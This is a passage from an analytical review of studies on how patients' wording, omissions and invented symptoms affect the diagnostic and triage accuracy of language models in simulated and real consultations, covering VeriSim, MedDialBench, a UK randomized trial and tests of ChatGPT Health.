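*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found a similar contrast for questions about treatment. The way a patient framed a question shifted the models' answers even when the evidence was the same, but using plain or technical language made no observable difference. Like the results on self-diagnosis, this suggests that models respond more to a hint about the expected answer than to an unprofessional style.

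Tone can have a large effect on advice. GPT-4o, for example, lost 10.1 points when descriptions included colourful language. This can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 2-point loss from a wrong self-diagnosis, because the first figure measures yes-or-no decisions about care and the second measures exam answers. There is also reason to expect tone to affect advice more than diagnosis, because alarm suggests that a problem is urgent but fits a heart attack, a panic attack and a kidney stone equally well, whereas a self-diagnosis points to one disease.

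A patient's theory could still change a model's advice by making the illness seem harmless. In the message about chest pain, the fear might lead a model to recommend calling an ambulance, while the curry might lead it to recommend an antacid and a night's rest. The experiments on self-diagnosis scored only the answer or the diagnosis, so they did not measure how often a harmless explanation would lead a model to advise waiting.

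## Tests in simulated consultations

A doctor who read the frightened man's message would ask which arm hurt and whether rest had helped before concluding that the curry was to blame. Most of the experiments so far required the model to answer from a single text, whereas a simulated consultation lets it ask follow-up questions. The patient's replies may supply facts that were left out or badly expressed, but each reply can also mislead the model.

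In a simulated consultation, one language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. Researchers give the patient model a list of medical facts, without the diagnosis, and instructions on how to behave. The doctor model starts with little or no information about the case. It asks a question, the patient model answers, and each model receives the whole conversation so far before its next turn. The conversation ends when the doctor model gives a diagnosis or reaches a limit on turns. Running the same cases with a cooperative patient and a difficult one shows how much the difficult behavior lowers diagnostic accuracy.

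The result depends on the doctor model's questions as well as on the patient's language. If the model doesn't ask the man about his arm, he may never mention that the pain is on the left, however clearly he would have answered. Some researchers therefore also report information coverage, the share of the patient's known relevant facts that comes out during the consultation.

Two experiments from 2026 used this method, and their main results conflict. Mansouri and colleagues found that noise lowered every model's accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. In *MedDialBench*, vague and incoherent patients did not measurably lower accuracy.

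### A loss of 15 to 25 points

Mansouri and colleagues' simulator, VeriSim, has six kinds of noise, each with five severity levels from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). The table paraphrases the instructions for a clean patient and for a patient at level 3.

| Kind of noise | Clean patient | Patient at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Gives exact dates and times | Has major gaps and may mix up the order of events |
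| Health literacy | Uses correct medical terms | Uses very basic words and cannot describe severity precisely |
| Emotional state | Reports symptoms calmly | Exaggerates symptoms and fears the worst |
| Communication style | Answers directly | Keeps changing the subject |
| Social and cultural | Shares everything | At first denies drinking, drug use and other stigmatized behaviour |
| Cognitive processing | Has no theory about the illness | Insists on a self-diagnosis and dismisses evidence against it |

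In the main test, every noisy patient had two of these problems at levels 1 to 3.

A model told to act confused may invent symptoms, so VeriSim checks each reply against the patient's record. Llama 3.1-70B first writes the patient's answer, then splits it into separate medical claims. For each claim, a search program finds the five closest entries in a database of about 80,000 medical terms. The entries include details such as what a drug treats, and labels mark those in the patient's record. The model then judges whether the record supports the claim. For example, a patient who takes metoprolol can say "my blood pressure pill", but a patient without diabetes can't mention a diabetes pill.

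The third step is refinement. If a claim fails the check, the model gets feedback that names the false claim and rewrites the answer. After two failed rewrites, the patient gives a fallback answer, saying they are not sure and asking for a different question. In a sample that Mansouri and colleagues traced, the first rewrite fixed 23% of the false claims caught, the second fixed 74%, and the remaining 3% led to the fallback answer.

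The check cut the rate of invented facts from 24.2% to 6.7%. Invented facts therefore can't explain most of the accuracy loss, because even if every conversation containing one had ended in a wrong diagnosis because of it, accuracy would have fallen by only about 7 points. However, the check lets a patient omit or deny a real symptom when the assigned noise justifies it.

The 300 cases came from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset, and MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of real emergency department visits. Seven open-weight models played the doctor.

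| Doctor model | Clean patients | Noisy patients | Loss (points) | Share of correct answers lost | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 18% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 20% | 35.3% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 20% | 35.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 20% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 35% | 48.8% |
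| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 35% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 42% | 55.1% |

The small models lost more accuracy than the large ones, even though their conversations lengthened more. Extra medical training did little to prevent this loss. BioMistral, a version of Mistral-7B with such training, lost only 2 points less than Mistral-7B itself.

Mansouri and colleagues also varied the number of kinds of noise per patient, using Qwen2.5-72B as the doctor. One kind lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, two by 15.3 and three by 18.0, so each additional kind had a smaller effect than the one before. Patients with three kinds were also rated less realistic, averaging 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.2 for patients with one.

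The loss in accuracy was about the same however strictly the researchers matched disease names. Qwen2.5-72B lost 15.1 points when a diagnosis had to match the answer key word for word, 15.3 with the usual procedure, and 14.9 when a language model was the only judge. Mistral-7B lost between 24.2 and 24.6 points across the three methods.

All three rules, though, can count sensible caution as an error. In one published conversation, a 54-year-old woman with chest pain and palpitations insists that she is having a heart attack. The doctor model orders heart tests and mentions that severe anxiety can cause the same symptoms. The answer key says "panic attack", so the model gets no credit, although few doctors would settle on panic before seeing the test results. (This patient had noise at level 4, which the main test left out.)

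Thirteen of the 14 accuracies in the table cannot be simple shares of 300 cases, which would end in .0, .3 or .7 when rounded to one decimal place. Mansouri and colleagues also report 2,100 conversations, one for each case and model, although testing both a clean and a noisy version of each case would take 4,200. They may have averaged several runs or dropped some conversations, but they describe neither. The exact losses in accuracy are therefore less certain than figures given to one decimal place would normally be.

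### Almost no loss from vague or incoherent patients

Most of VeriSim's patients had two problems at once, and the published accuracies are not broken down by kind of noise, so it's impossible to tell which problem lowered accuracy. *MedDialBench* tested problems one at a time. It started with 107 practice cases for clinical exams in which students interview an actor, and kept the 85 that at least one of its five doctor models could diagnose with a cooperative patient. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient. It had 8 to 16 facts about the case in everyday language and mentioned only the main complaint in its first turn. The doctor model could then ask questions for up to 20 turns.

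The researchers varied five aspects of the patient's behaviour, each at a moderate and an extreme level, and wrote a script for each case. The ten resulting difficult patients, the cooperative patient and six pairs of extreme behaviours made 17 configurations, with 7,225 conversations in total.

With cooperative patients, Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed 90.6% of the cases correctly, GPT-5.4 82.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 77.6%, DeepSeek V3.2 74.1% and Qwen 3.5 Plus 69.4%. The next table averages the results of the five models. Its last column shows how many models had a statistically significant loss of accuracy, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

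| Patient's behaviour | Mean accuracy | Change (points) | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | – | – |
| Vague | 79.5% | +0.7 | 0 |
| Incoherent | 81.2% | +2.4 | 0 |
| Reluctant to share | 76.0% | −2.8 | 0 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% | −9.9 | 2 |
| Impatient | 72.2% | −6.6 | 1 |
| Dominates the conversation | 70.6% | −8.2 | 1 |
| Partly misunderstands the illness | 73.0% | −5.9 | 1 |
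| Denies findings | 68.5% | −10.3 | 2 |
| Sometimes contradicts themselves | 75.8% | −3.1 | 0 |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5% | −22.4 | 5 |

Diagnostic accuracy fell considerably when simulated patients gave false facts or left facts out, but poor expression did not measurably reduce it. Inventing facts was the only behaviour that significantly affected every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest starting accuracy but also the largest drop from invented facts, 30.6 points.

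The researchers chose the cases based on the models' success with cooperative patients. If the baseline accuracies come from those same consultations, they include some lucky successes, which would make the models' accuracy with every difficult patient look slightly worse by comparison. This bias would exaggerate any loss of accuracy, so it cannot explain why vague and incoherent patients caused none.

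The incoherent patients talked a lot and revealed slightly more facts than cooperative patients, which the researchers acknowledge may be why the doctor models' accuracy held up.

### When two problems occur together

Incoherence was harmful in some combinations. To check whether two behaviours worsen each other's effects, the researchers calculated the ratio of observed to expected accuracy. The expected accuracy assumes that each behaviour preserves the same fraction of correct diagnoses whether or not the other is present.

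The models' average accuracy fell from 78.8% at baseline to 56.5% with patients who invent symptoms, or about 72% of the baseline. With incoherent patients it was 81.2%, or 103% of the baseline. If the two effects were independent, accuracy with a patient who does both would be about 58.2% (56.5% × 1.03). The models actually averaged 40.9%, which is 0.70 times that prediction, so the combination reduced accuracy more than the separate effects predict.

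The other two pairs that included invention had ratios of 0.78 and 0.81, while the three pairs without it ranged from 0.97 to 1.09. Adding incoherence to withholding made almost no difference (69.2% compared with 68.9%), but adding it to invention led to a further loss of 15.6 points. A possible reason is that a doctor model needs some clear answers to detect that an invented symptom doesn't fit. The effect also varied a lot between models, with a ratio of 0.86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.53 for DeepSeek V3.2.

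One case in *MedDialBench* shows how such a combination can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A 59-year-old man has a harmless form of vertigo triggered by head movement. In the script for invention, he first says that the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes, then agrees that it was closer to three. All five models made the right diagnosis with this script. They also did so when he only withheld facts, because their questions eventually brought out the short duration and the link to head movement. When he did both, he gave the false duration and withheld the true one, and four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The fifth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, got it right after asking whether the dizziness had started when he rolled over in bed.

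### What more questions recovered

*MedDialBench* concludes that thorough questioning can recover facts a patient withholds but can't make up for invented ones. With cooperative patients, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 took 17 to 18 turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 9 to 11. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, information coverage fell by 12 to 14 points for the two models that asked more and by 16 to 18 for the two that asked less.

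The effect on diagnosis is less clear. With the same patients, the two models that asked more lost an average of 10.6 points of accuracy, compared with 15.3 for the two that asked less. But when patients only withheld facts, the average losses were nearly the same, at 10.0 and 11.8 points. Qwen 3.5 Plus took about 12 turns and lost less than any of these four models in both conditions, 5.9 points.

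The claim about invented symptoms is also weaker than it sounds. It is based on how often false information misled the model, which was in 22% to 32% of consultations regardless of how many questions the model asked. A language model judged whether this had happened, and a second one agreed with it only moderately. Accuracy fell less for the models that asked more questions. With patients who invented symptoms, the two models that asked more lost 19.4 points on average, and the two that asked less lost 26.5. It is unclear whether the extra questions were the reason, because the comparison covers only five models and they differ in many other ways.

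Sometimes a single question did reveal that a patient was inventing symptoms. One patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, with fever, stiff muscles and confusion. In the configuration that combined invention with denial, the patient made up a headache and a sore neck, and four models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6, which usually asked the fewest questions, asked about medicines, learned that the patient took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the right diagnosis.

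*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested question limits more directly by varying the maximum length of the consultation. The doctor models' questions became more relevant as the limit rose, but accuracy mostly stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians who questioned the same simulated patient made the right diagnosis 48% of the time, in an average of 7 turns. Five models averaged 27% in 12 turns. The gap shows that the patient could give useful information that the models often failed to ask for. It may have narrowed since, because these were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

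### Why the two results differ

With only 85 cases, *MedDialBench* could miss modest losses in accuracy. The smallest loss that can be significant in an exact version of the researchers' test is six cases, or 7 points, and then only if no case changes from wrong to right. In the published results, no loss below 10.6 points was significant, and one of 14.1 points was not. The researchers report statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) above 86% for every model, but it can't be that high for a loss of 5 points.

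The published data rule out low power as the main explanation for the absence of a loss as large as VeriSim's. With vague patients, the five models' changes ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 7.1. If the five are treated as a sample of similar models, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is roughly −5 to +6 points with vague patients and −2 to +7 with incoherent ones. These intervals ignore the uncertainty from the choice of cases, but including it would hardly widen them to −15. Strict scoring is also an unlikely explanation, because VeriSim's loss was almost the same under three scoring rules.

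Model generation is harder to rule out. VeriSim's doctor models date from 2023 and 2024, while those in *MedDialBench* are one or two generations newer. Size mattered within VeriSim, where models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost an average of 22.8 points and those with 70 billion or more lost 15.9. A recent Gemini model was also stable across patient registers, which suggests that newer models cope better with informal language. But the two experiments had no models in common, so the effect of the models can't be separated from that of the patients. Starting accuracy doesn't help either. Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.5% with VeriSim's clean patients and GPT-5.4 scored 82.4% with cooperative patients in *MedDialBench*, but these scores probably reflect the cases more than the models.

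Mansouri and colleagues compressed the 70-billion-parameter models to 4-bit precision, which could make them more sensitive to wording, as it did Llama 3.1-8B in the test by Alkaeed and colleagues. But compression is unlikely to be the main cause of the accuracy losses in VeriSim. The large models were compressed in the tests with clean patients too, so any general loss of ability would lower accuracy with both clean and noisy patients. The small models lost the most accuracy, and the researchers mention no compression for them.

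The length of the replies may matter more. VeriSim's patients had to keep each answer under 50 words and could not volunteer symptoms. A rambling patient who spends 40 words on a family trip has fewer than ten left to describe the cough, while a clean patient can use the whole answer for facts. The incoherent patients in *MedDialBench* talked at length and still gave their facts. *MedDialBench* suggests testing patients who are both unclear and brief, which would show how much the extra words helped.

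"Noise" also meant different things in the two experiments. VeriSim's noise includes withholding facts and insisting on a self-diagnosis. If every pair of problems was equally likely, 60% of pairs (9 of 15) would include at least one of these two. Adding poor memory, which can blur or falsify dates, raises the share to 80%. Mansouri and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a mixture of ambiguous language, deliberate withholding and irrelevant details.

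Even noise that Mansouri and colleagues intended as a wording change can remove facts. In their example of poor memory combined with limited health literacy, the clean patient describes a sharp, stabbing pain in the left side of the chest that spreads to the left arm. The noisy patient says that the chest feels bad, "like something heavy", and that "my arm feels weird too". They treat the two answers as different expressions of the same symptoms, but the second answer also changes the content. It omits which side hurts and replaces a stabbing pain with a heavy one, and these two kinds of pain point to different diseases.

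A rough calculation suggests that withholding and self-diagnosis are only part of the explanation. In *MedDialBench*, the closest behaviours, withholding facts and denying findings, each lowered accuracy by about 10 points. If withholding and self-diagnosis had the same effect on Qwen2.5-72B in VeriSim, and the other four kinds of noise were harmless, patients with a single kind of noise would lower accuracy by an average of 20 / 6, or about 3.3 points. The actual loss was 9.7 points. Either the older model was more vulnerable to these behaviours, or the other kinds of noise also did harm.

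VeriSim's clean patients also use medical terms such as "epigastric pain" and give the exact time a symptom began, while the cooperative patients in *MedDialBench* already use everyday language. Any accuracy lost because patients use everyday words instead of medical terms would therefore count as an effect of noise in VeriSim, but would already have lowered the baseline in *MedDialBench*.

These differences make the conflict much smaller than the headline results suggest. Mansouri and colleagues compared an ideal patient with one who was often less informative as well as less clear, whereas *MedDialBench* compared an ordinary cooperative patient with one who was only less clear. The published data don't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the simulated patients and how much from the models. Breaking down VeriSim's existing results by kind of noise would help, but testing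 a recent model with VeriSim's patients would help more.

### Tests of newer models

Mohamed and colleagues tested fifteen models as doctors, including Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,387 cases from exams and a medical journal. For each case, they kept the simulated patient's medical record the same and changed the patient's education, fluency in English, emotional state or occupation. Accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated. Broken English and a manual worker's way of talking also lowered accuracy, while emotion had modest effects that varied by model.

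Those 7 to 8 points measure more than wording. Under the instructions, a patient with elementary schooling answers in one to three sentences, while one with medical training uses five to eight. The most educated patients can also suggest diagnoses. In one sample answer, a patient with pain in the upper right abdomen wonders whether it is cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor model may do better with this patient simply by adopting a good suggestion.

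Having to ask for the facts lowered accuracy far more than the patient's education did. The models were 13 to 39 points more accurate when they read the complete record at once than when they held a consultation. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate of the fifteen, scored 72% with the complete record and 42% in consultations. Changing the model that played the patient had little effect. With GPT-4o as the doctor, three different patient models gave accuracies of 29%, 30% and 31% on 100 cases. This is some evidence that the main results of VeriSim and *MedDialBench*, which each rely on a single patient model, would hold with a different one, although their simulated patients had more complicated roles.

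*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer models in simulated consultations based on 579 cases from medical journals and teaching materials. GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable diagnosis in 67% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 78% and Gemini 4 Argon in 80%. Models that asked more questions tended to do better. GPT-6 Luna covered an average of 8.5 points in its questions and reached 39%, while Claude Opus 5 covered 24.2 and reached 79%. As in the earlier comparison, the models also differ in ways other than how much they ask.

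About 62% of the patients or relatives who spoke in these consultations were distressed, but only 6% had limited health literacy. Each case had one fixed speaker, with no calmer or clearer version for comparison, so the results don't show how much distress reduced diagnostic accuracy. Zhu and colleagues checked that their simulated patients kept to the facts and raised the concerns in their scripts, but they point out that these checks don't establish that the patients behave like real ones.

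## Evidence from real patients and products in use

Only tests with real people can show whether simulated patients behave like them. Some of the experiments on single texts started from patients' own words. Mishra and colleagues used questions from the public to test an internal signal of correctness, and the MedPerturb dataset includes Reddit posts, but neither measured how often a model identified the right disease. Evidence from people who describe an illness themselves is scarcer and harder to interpret, because researchers can't hold the medical facts fixed when they let people write what they like.

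### Patients' own accounts of rare diseases

Kendall Flaharty and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran an early test of ten models in 2024. The best was GPT-4, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions*, a summary from NHGRI, the NIH institute where they worked, the researchers chose 63 genetic conditions and took three to five common symptoms of each from textbooks and other reference works. They put these symptoms into a standard question that asked for the most likely condition. The models' initial accuracy ranged from 21% to 90%.

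The researchers also asked patients at NIH's research hospital to write about their own conditions and symptoms. The replies ran from one sentence to a few paragraphs. On these, the best model was right 21% of the time and the worst 1%.

The best score therefore fell by 69 points. Rarity may be one reason, because patients at this hospital often have extremely rare diseases, about which a model may have learned very little. To check, the researchers wrote standard questions about the same ultrarare diseases, and accuracy improved, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. But NHGRI does not report how much accuracy improved, so rarity may still account for much of the gap.

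The standard questions differed from the patients' descriptions in facts as well as wording, so NHGRI isn't justified in attributing the rest to the patients' varied phrasing and format. A standard question lists the typical symptoms of a disease, while a patient lists only the ones she has and thinks worth mentioning. For Marfan syndrome, one of the 63 conditions, a textbook question might mention unusual height, long fingers and a dislocated lens in the eye, but someone with the syndrome might write only about back pain and poor eyesight. No geneticist could make the diagnosis from that, however well the patient phrased it. Flaharty told Barnes in an interview in *Inside AJHG* that real patients don't always have the textbook pattern of symptoms and also describe themselves in different ways.

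A separate test suggests vocabulary was a smaller problem. When the researchers replaced medical terms with everyday ones, such as "a big head" for "macrocephaly", accuracy fell, but seven of the ten models still beat a Google search. Flaharty told Barnes that the most exciting result was the models' ability to answer accurately in both medical and lay language. Atypical or missing symptoms and rarity therefore probably explain more of the 69 points than everyday words do. Measuring the effect of wording properly would require a clinician to rewrite each patient's account in orderly prose without adding or removing a symptom.

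### A randomized trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people question the models themselves and kept the conversations, so we can see where correct answers were lost. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and imagined being the patient. Participants then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions on which they based that choice.

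The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers), or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

Four doctors who had not written the scenarios listed the relevant conditions for each one, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them. This standard is looser than top-1 accuracy, but only slightly for the participants, who named an average of 1.33 conditions.

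Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People identified the illness better with their usual methods than with a model. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller for triage, because the models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better or worse than the control group.

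The conversations show that much of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% came after participants had described the case to the model, so noisy descriptions don't account for all of it. The next table gives the share of cases in which a model mentioned at least one relevant condition, first when it had the full scenario and then at any point in a conversation with a participant.

| Model | With the full scenario | In conversation | Loss (points) |
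|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 26.3 |

About 26 of the 60 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition. The other 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer, and better symptom descriptions would not recover them.

#### What users left out

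Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without being asked.

Omissions may not explain all of the 26-point loss, although they occurred in a similar share of conversations (nine of 30, or 30%). A model can often name a relevant condition from a partial description, so some of those nine conversations may still have succeeded, and 30 conversations are too few to settle the question. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test the conditions the model suggested.

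The questions people asked probably lowered the score too. Several users mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which are more likely to get a comment on stress than a list of diseases. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for the relevant conditions. Some of the 26 points may therefore reflect what people asked for rather than how well they described the symptoms.

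#### What the models got wrong

In two conversations, the model wrote almost entirely about a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In two more, it gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied further details. In another example, a model gave a user in Britain part of a US telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, recommending both.

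In the most alarming example, two users sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. This looks like the sensitivity to small wording changes that Alkaeed and colleagues measured in multiple-choice questions, but it could also be ordinary variation between runs.

#### What users ignored

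The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been nearly as accurate, so the conversations did little to help people tell good suggestions from bad ones. A correct suggestion was also not enough by itself. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

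None of the participants was ill, so pain and fear did not affect their descriptions. They also didn't have to rely on memory, because they could paraphrase a clear text that three doctors had worded without specialist terms. The trial is a good test of how people choose what to report, because each scenario included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, and participants had to decide what to type. Real patients must make the same decision without a text, which could make their omissions worse, although they can also answer follow-up questions about symptoms that no scenario mentions.

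The models tested are also old. OpenAI told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that an earlier study, probably this one, had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may well ask better questions, which would help when patients leave out details. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of the scenarios when it had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could add very little here. Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer models would do better with real users.

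### Simulated users in the same trial

The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. It answered the same two questions with the help of one of the three models. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did.

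The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also a poor guide to which cases people find hard. When Bean and colleagues compared scores scenario by scenario, the simulated users' success at naming conditions had no relationship to the real participants' success with any of the three models. The relationship was weak for choosing the right level of care. The simulated users also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

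This is a serious warning about simulated consultations in general, but it applies less directly to VeriSim and *MedDialBench*. The trial's simulated user was cooperative, with no instructions to forget, ramble or withhold facts. It also had to judge the model's suggestions, which the simulated patients in VeriSim and *MedDialBench* did not. Nobody has yet compared a deliberately difficult simulated patient with real people describing the same cases, so simulated consultations are a doubtful guide to how much accuracy models lose with real patients, even if the comparison between different kinds of noise holds up.

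### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through the same web page that the public uses (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote all the cases, so the test involved no real patients.

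The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers wrote 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 replies. Each reply had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The test therefore measured triage and did not score diagnosis.

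In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That was 33 of 64 replies, which came from only four vignettes about two conditions. Severe asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, accounted for the other five. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the product's 128 replies undertriaged the patient.

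The ketoacidosis errors were not failures of diagnosis. The product recognized the condition, called it early or mild, and recommended care outside hospital.

The 52% counts only emergencies, so it is not comparable with most figures from tools in use. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes studies in which undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2% of assessments, and none of those studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tool. Ramaswamy and colleagues' figures for Black and white patients (17.0% and 14.3%) imply that ChatGPT Health undertriaged about 16% of cases with a single correct answer. That is within the review's range, although the tools in the review may not be language models and were used on a different mix of patients.

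#### Minimized symptoms and missing results

The comments from friends and family, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", are the closest thing in the test to a noisy description. They had no significant effect in cases with one correct level of care. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of replies (32 of 240) with the comments, compared with 3.3% (8 of 240) without them.

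In their summary, Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this effect to friends or family who minimized the symptoms, and say that most shifts were towards less urgent care. That majority was 21 of 40 shifts, and eight of the 40 happened without any comment. In their methods, they also mention comments that raised a false alarm, which would be expected to push the advice towards more urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. So other people's opinions can change a close decision, but there is little sign here that a reassuring friend leads the product to give dangerous advice.

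Missing test results had a much larger effect. Accuracy was 77.9% for vignettes with objective findings and 54.6% for those without, and most of the difference came from patients who could safely stay at home. In one case, a 24-year-old has had a sore throat for three days. When the vignette included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home in all 16 variants. Without those results, it recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours in 81% of variants.

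That counts as an error because the answer key gives the same correct answer for both versions. But a doctor without a strep result might reasonably want one. This resembles the psoriasis case in the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark, where the key stayed the same after the text changed. The version without laboratory results is also more realistic, since hardly anyone who types symptoms into a phone has test results available.

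Extra facts could also do harm. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis helpline banner in all 16 variants of the message. It displayed the banner in none of the 16 variants that also included normal blood test results, although those results had no bearing on the danger he was in.

### The same cases in a patient's words

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that it was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Gizmodo reported the company's argument that follow-up questions in real use can change the assessment of risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that clean vignettes instead make the test lenient, because real users leave symptoms out.

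In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this dispute. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient's message, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. A doctor compared the rewrites with the originals and found that eight of the 60 had changed the content or the urgency, so the researchers replaced those.

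They also varied the answer format. The original instructions required a letter from A to D and prohibited clarifying questions. In other versions, the models answered in prose, and two language models matched each reply to a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable level of care (60 cases) | Emergencies undertriaged (4 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
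| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with patients' wording when the models gave a letter and slightly lower when they wrote prose. If the wording had made the cases harder to understand, accuracy should have fallen for both forms of answer. The comparison of letters is imperfect because the original instructions also asked for an explanation and a confidence score. Still, this is good evidence that a wording change does little harm to triage by models from early 2026, and the doctor's check makes it better controlled than most such tests.

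In the emergency cases, every prose reply that the judges counted as undertriage was one level too low, at "within 24 to 48 hours". For the patient with ketoacidosis and no laboratory results, the models typically told him to check his glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. When asked to choose a lettered option for the same message, they chose the emergency department every time. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose replies made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question.

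That partly supports OpenAI's point about follow-up questions. But a conditional answer is only safe if the patient can act on it, and someone who is confused from ketoacidosis may not manage to test his own blood. Most replies still rated the asthma attack without test results below an emergency, whatever the format, though the doctor who audited the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for that patient.

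Letting a model answer in prose can also raise its score. In a smaller test with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of replies when they had to answer with a letter, but in all replies when they could write freely. Changing the answer format sometimes affects the score far more than any change in wording does.

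Missing facts had a steadier effect. With the original wording and letter answers, accuracy was 86.7% on cases with objective findings and 76.9% on cases with symptoms alone. With patients' wording and prose answers, it was 84.7% and 72.6%. In both formats, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower without the objective findings, although the answer key again did not change to account for their absence.

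### Real patients before a clinic visit

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) with ill patients who described their own symptoms. Google funded the study and employs many of the researchers. AMIE used Google's Gemini 2.5 models with instructions for taking a medical history. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston typed to AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. Two missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis.

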